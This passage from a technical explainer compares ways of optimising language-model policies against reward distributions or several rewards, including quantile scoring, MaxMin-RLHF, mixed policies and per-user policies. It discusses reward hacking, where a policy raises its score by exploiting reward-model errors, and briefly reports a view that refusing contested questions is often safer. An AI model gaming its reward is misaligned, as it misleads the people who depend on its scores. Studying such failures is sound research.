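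A low ε also doesn't guarantee high average utility, because a few errors can greatly reduce it. Suppose one response in 1,000 is harmful, and the reward model scores it above all the others but ranks everything else correctly. It gets only 0.2% of pairs wrong. Best-of-16 returns a harmful response 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time.

Sriraman and Block suggest choosing at random from a fixed top fraction of the samples instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. If the system picks from the top sixteenth, the risk in this example stays at about 1.6% however many samples it draws.

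## What changes when the policy is optimised against a distribution or several rewards?

Nothing changes if the optimiser uses only the mean of each distribution, because the mean doesn't show how much people disagree. Methods that also use the spread, or that keep a separate reward for each group, can produce very different policies. In tests, these methods have made reward models less likely to favour unsafe answers and have helped simulated minorities. Almost none of these tests asked people who disagree to judge the resulting policies.

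In the earlier example, response A has a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while response B has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 2. An optimiser that uses the mean picks B. A risk-averse optimiser can instead score each response by a low quantile, the reward that only a fraction q of annotators fall below. For a normal distribution, this is:

r_q = μ + Φ⁻¹(q) · σ

Φ⁻¹(q) is the value below which a fraction q of the standard normal distribution lies. At q = 10% it is −1.28, so A scores 0.74, B scores −1.36, and the optimiser picks A. Even slight caution reverses the choice, because A scores higher at any q below about 46%.

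The effect on a trained policy is much larger than you would expect from the difference in scores. With equal starting probabilities and β at 0.1, the best policy for the mean produces B 88% of the time. The best policy for the 10% quantile produces B less than once in a billion responses, even though 54% of annotators prefer it. Risk aversion changes which response the policy favours, but doesn't stop the policy from concentrating on one response.

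Some methods subtract a multiple of the standard deviation, μ − λσ, which for a normal distribution is the same as using a quantile. Others use a soft minimum:

−(1/k) · log( average of e^(−k · reward) )

For a normal distribution this equals μ − kσ²/2, the mean minus a variance penalty. It approaches the mean as k approaches zero, and the lowest reward anyone assigns as k grows. Developers who have a separate reward for each group can also maximise the reward of the worst-off group, train one policy per reward, or train a single policy that takes information about the user as input.

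### Scoring by a low quantile

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell tested risk aversion on the jailbreak prompts described earlier. They scored each response by the 1% quantile of its predicted distribution and counted how often the unsafe answer scored higher than the safe one. All the models in the table learned from the combined helpfulness and harmlessness labels.

| Reward model | Score used | Unsafe answer preferred | Helpfulness accuracy |
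|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance | 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best risk-averse model rated the unsafe answer higher about half as often as the standard model did, but its helpfulness accuracy was 2 points lower. The improvement came entirely from scoring by the quantile, because both distributional models did worse than the standard one when scored by their means. Switching the categorical model from the mean to the quantile did not reduce its accuracy.

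The quantile works well here because the labels follow two conflicting criteria. An answer that helps someone do harm gets a high reward under one criterion and a low reward under the other, so its reward distribution is wide and its low quantile is very low. Siththaranjan and colleagues say that if the criteria are known, it would be better to train a separate model for each and combine them explicitly. Risk aversion is useful when nobody recorded which criterion applied, for example because annotators read the instructions differently.

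The test didn't involve training a policy, so it doesn't show that a chatbot optimised against the quantile would resist jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning would also push the policy towards responses whose spread the reward model underestimates, and a fixed set of answer pairs can't reveal that problem.

Fang and colleagues optimised a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy against 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref. For best-of-n, the policy generated 64 responses to each of 500 prompts, and each reward model selected the response it ranked highest among the first n. For reinforcement learning, they ran PPO on about 20,000 prompts with β set to 0.02. UltraRM-13b, a larger reward model that outputs single scores, then scored the responses from both methods.

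The mean-and-variance models with extra threshold ratings chose better responses in best-of-n than the other models, and scoring by lower quantiles improved the results further. They also remained stable in PPO, while the mean-and-variance model without those ratings and the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels quickly deteriorated. Predicting a variance is therefore not enough to prevent this. As in the accuracy tests, the advantage may come from the stronger models that supplied the extra ratings.

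UltraRM's scores also provide little information about disagreement, because a single score per response can't distinguish a response that everyone moderately likes from one that divides people. The better scores at lower quantiles show that responses UltraRM scores low often have a wide predicted spread. This could be because the reward model is less accurate on unusual responses.

A milder penalty made little difference in *Diffusion Reward Models*. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean, equivalent to the 34% quantile of a normal distribution, improved best-of-n results by 0.06 to 0.38 points across nine settings. In the same paper, a policy trained with PPO scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, compared with 73.6 for a policy trained on FsfairX, a single-score model. But the higher-scoring run averaged the 32 sampled rewards before passing them to PPO, so the gain can't come from using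 their spread.

### When the spread comes from the model's errors

Penalising a response for a wide spread in its predicted reward is easier to justify when the spread means that the reward model may be wrong. If each response has one true value and the system picks the response with the highest noisy estimate, it will often pick one whose value was overestimated. The penalty counters this without overriding anyone's preferences.

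*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) illustrates the benefit of accounting for variance in reward estimates with an example of three options. Choosing at random earns an average reward of 1.48. A policy optimised on the noisy estimates alone has a 39% chance of doing worse than that, and taking their variance into account reduces the chance to 0.15%. The paper is motivated by differences in the scores that reward models give the same response, not by disagreement among people.

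*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) applies the idea to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The paper's version gives scores less weight when the reward model's uncertainty is high. On three preference datasets, this reduced reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

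*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* combines both sources of spread. It divides an action's estimated value μ by a factor that grows with the disagreement between models, σ_m, and between annotators, σ_h:

score = μ / (1 + λ(α · σ_m + β · σ_h))

The developer chooses the weights λ, α and β (this β is unrelated to the KL penalty). In a simulated grid with three trap squares that gave a misleading reward, the method cut trap visits by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274 over the last 100 episodes. Average reward also fell, from 166 to 1.2. Most of that drop is trap reward that the agent was right to give up, but reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, so with an average of 1.2 the agent probably seldom reached it. The annotators were three simulated sources of noise, and the experiments didn't involve a language model.

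Dividing by the spread would also cause problems with ordinary reward models, because their scores have no fixed zero. If the factor is 1 + σ, A scores 1/1.2 = 0.83 and B scores 1.2/3 = 0.40, so A ranks higher. Subtracting 3 from both means shouldn't change the ranking, but the scores become −1.67 and −0.60, so B ranks higher. The paper's guarantee that uncertainty lowers the score covers only positive values. Quantiles avoid this problem because subtracting 3 from every reward lowers every quantile by 3.

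Spread can also arise between criteria. In *RVPO*, Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) train models on up to 17 separate rewards, such as the items in a medical marking scheme. Averaging the rewards would let a high score for correctness offset a low score for safety, so they use a soft minimum, which penalises uneven scores. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, their 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.254, compared with 0.207 for an earlier multi-reward method. Penalising unevenness makes sense here because a good medical answer should meet every criterion, but it is less clear that a good answer must please every annotator.

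### Whom does caution protect?

When the spread comes from differences of taste, optimising for a low quantile protects people who would be harmed by a response but gives no weight to large benefits for others. In the college-admissions example, mentioning the Pell Grant makes 80% of students worse off by 1 unit and the poorer 20% better off by 10. The 10% quantile is −1, compared with 0 for leaving the information out, so a risk-averse optimiser would omit it, as would one that used the Bradley-Terry score.

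If the stakes were reversed, so that most students gained 1 and a fifth lost 10, the 10% quantile would be −10 and the rule would protect the minority, which a majority vote would not. But the rule would not protect a minority of 5%, because the 10% quantile would then fall among the students who gained. The choice of quantile therefore determines how small a minority the rule can protect.

Defenders of risk aversion can reply that some harms matter more than missed benefits. Helping someone build a weapon, for example, is usually worse than failing to give a few people an excellent answer. This supports using a low quantile for safety, where Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it, but not for length or style.

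Developers can also use the spread without penalising it. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that, before releasing a model, developers read the responses with wide predicted distributions to find out why people might disagree. In the student example, a reader would quickly see that the chatbot should ask about family income.

### Raising the worst-off group

If developers can separate annotators into groups, they can protect each one directly. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, look for the policy that maximises:

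min over groups u of [ average r_u(x, y) under π ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_start)

Here r_u is the reward model for group u. The method requires data on which annotator made each choice, but the groups don't have to be specified in advance. It starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the model that gives that person's choices the highest probability. It then retrains each model on the choices of its assigned annotators, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. During reinforcement learning, each update finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and improves the policy for that group.

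The first test used GPT-2 to write film reviews. Of the simulated annotators, 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. A policy trained on a single reward wrote positive but long reviews. The MaxMin policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short, which was possible because the two preferences are compatible. When groups want opposite things, the MaxMin policy has to alternate between them or find a compromise.

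The larger test used Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, and pairs of user groups simulated by GPT-4. A single reward model's accuracy for the second group fell from 70% when the groups were the same size to 42% when the first group was ten times larger. Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with the original model's, judging by each group's preferences. Each cell in the table gives the win rate for the first group, then the second.

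| Pair of groups | MaxMin | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, first group 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| P2 | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| P3 | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

The MaxMin policy beats the last column by 10 to 15 points for the smaller group, without doing worse for the larger one. But its reward models seem to have been trained on groups of equal size, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. Against that column, the second group gains 8, 2 and 3 points. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 7 points, so these gains could easily be due to chance. The simulated users also had clear, consistent tastes, and the algorithm sorted all of them correctly after four rounds. Sorting real annotators would be much harder, since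 a person's past choices have barely improved predictions on PRISM.

It is also unclear which group is worst off because, as with Ana and Ben, the answer depends on where each scale starts. Developers could fix this by measuring each group's gain over the starting model, but that can change the decision. In the student example, the gains from mentioning the grant are −1 and 10. The lower gain is −1, compared with 0 for saying nothing, so the policy wouldn't mention the grant.

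Suppose we also knew how well off the students were to begin with, say 5 for the richer ones and −5 for the poorer ones. Mentioning the grant would lower the richer students to 4 and raise the poorer ones to 5. The lowest level would rise from −5 to 4, so MaxMin would now favour mentioning it. The egalitarian case for MaxMin depends on how well off people are, which we can't infer from their choices between responses.

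The rule also ignores the size of each group. If a response made 99% of users 5 units better off and the other 1% one unit worse off, a policy that maximised the lowest gain would reject it.

### Unstable training and mixed policies

*MPO* (2025) says that balancing competing rewards makes MaxMin-RLHF training unstable, and that its several reward models and repeated reinforcement learning require a lot of computation. The instability arises because each update serves only the group that is currently worst off. If two groups are nearly level, helping one can put the other last, and the target switches back and forth.

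The paper's alternative is to train a policy for each preference separately and mix them afterwards. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows why mixing can work. If π₁ and π₂ are the best policies for rewards r₁ and r₂, then:

π₁(y)^w · π₂(y)^(1−w) ∝ π_start(y) · e^((w · r₁(y) + (1−w) · r₂(y))/β)

The right-hand side is the best policy for a weighted average of the two rewards. If one policy favours response A by 9 to 1 and the other favours B by 4 to 1, an equally weighted mixture favours A by √(9 × 1/4), or 1.5 to 1. Developers can change the weights without further reinforcement learning. They can also approximate the MaxMin policy this way, because the MaxMin policy is the best policy for some weighted average of the groups' rewards.

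The formula is exact only for whole responses and perfectly trained policies. Language models generate one word at a time, and mixing their probabilities at each word gives an approximation.

### Training on real disagreement

Few studies train policies on labels from people who disagreed. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses on five qualities, and they gave different ratings in 85% of cases. The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models with direct preference optimization, using five ways of handling disagreement: keeping every rating, taking the majority, averaging, keeping only unanimous ratings, or using the first rater's answer.

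Keeping every rating reduced the toxicity of the models' answers by about 53% more than majority voting did. This is good evidence that combining ratings before training can discard useful information. But keeping every rating also left about three times as many training examples (5,475 instead of at most 1,761), which may account for part of the gain. Toxicity also doesn't measure how well a policy serves people who disagree, because a less toxic answer is scored as better for everyone.

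Ali and colleagues also trained separate models on the ratings of different social groups. Models trained on ratings from liberal, White and female participants did 3 to 5 percentage points better on emotional awareness or toxicity than those trained on ratings from conservative, Black and male participants, respectively. The choice of group therefore affects the policy, but people within each group also disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each group, so training a policy for each demographic group would leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

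Other studies use annotators' identities to reduce disagreement. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the reliability of each of MultiPref's 227 annotators while training the policy, and gives less weight to labels from unreliable ones. In a simple model of this kind, reliability is the probability that an annotator picks the better response. If one annotator with a reliability of 0.9 picks A and two with reliabilities of 0.6 pick B, the odds that A is better are (0.9/0.1) / (0.6/0.4)², or 4 to 1, even though most of the annotators picked B.

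The method found a reliable majority and a smaller group of annotators whose labels it largely discounted, and it improved the policy according to two AI judges. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) reports similar benefits on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Discounting those labels is right if the annotators were careless. But someone who consistently prefers short answers when most people want long ones would also look unreliable, and the AI judges' scores can't show whether the policy now serves that person worse.

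*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* notes that very few public datasets have several labels per example, and HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators. This shortage helps explain why many studies rely on simulated users. A more convincing test would have new people from the same population compare the finished policies' answers, and would report how many prefer each policy and how the least satisfied group fares.

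### One policy for each user

A policy that takes the user into account can avoid the trade-off between groups. The best policy for user u has the same formula as before, with that user's reward r_u(x, y) replacing the shared one. When 58% of people prefer A and 42% prefer B, a policy that identified users' preferences correctly 80% of the time would satisfy 80% of users. If it were right less than 58% of the time, it would satisfy fewer users than a policy that always produced A.

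*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on varied preferences has focused on the reward model rather than on personalising the policy. A personalised policy can't make up for a reward model that learns nothing useful about individuals. Personal weights added almost no accuracy on PRISM and Community Alignment, so there is little reason to expect a personalised policy to please people more on those datasets.

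### Three ways to deploy a set of policies

Developers can instead train a small set of policies, one for each member of a calibrated ensemble of reward models. Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use such a set:

- **Balanced:** The system collects an answer from every policy and either shows them all or combines them into one statement. This suits advice and brainstorming.
- **Steerable:** For each prompt, the system uses the policy that best matches a preference the user has stated. This suits personal assistants.
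- **Distributional:** The system picks a policy at random, in proportion to its weight in the ensemble. This suits creative work, where variety across many requests matters.

Suppose one policy always writes A and has a weight of 58%, and another always writes B and has the remaining 42%. Choosing between them at random with these weights reproduces the split in the vote, but satisfies fewer people than always writing A. Showing both answers gives everyone the one they prefer, but the system has to generate two answers and users have more to read. Letting users choose a policy could satisfy everyone with one answer, if they can say what they want.

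Showing several answers also addresses Chua and colleagues' concern that a method designed for diverse preferences can still reduce several acceptable answers to one. Quantile scoring and MaxMin training usually have this problem when one response scores clearly highest.

Each policy needs its own training run and storage, which limits how many are practical. Halpern and colleagues argue that a few are enough, since their ensembles improved little beyond about six reward models. They also prefer a small set because very fine tailoring could create echo chambers. Prompting a single model to adopt different viewpoints would require less training and storage, but they cite evidence that models often give inconsistent or stereotyped answers to such prompts.

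An ensemble can match people's votes on every pair and still produce a policy that doesn't write what people like best. In the earlier example, half the annotators prefer shorter summaries and half longer, so every pair splits 50/50. If one member of the ensemble ranks the summaries medium, short, long and the other ranks them long, short, medium, the ensemble reproduces every split exactly. The first member's policy would write medium summaries, which are nobody's favourite. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't prevent this, and that developers would need people to rank larger sets of responses or pick the best from each.

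They did not fine-tune any policies, so it is unknown whether the differences between their reward models would survive reinforcement learning. They also don't recommend reflecting the population's views on every topic. On highly contested questions, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer, although refusing too often makes a system less useful, and an answer that seems neutral can still frame the question in a biased way.
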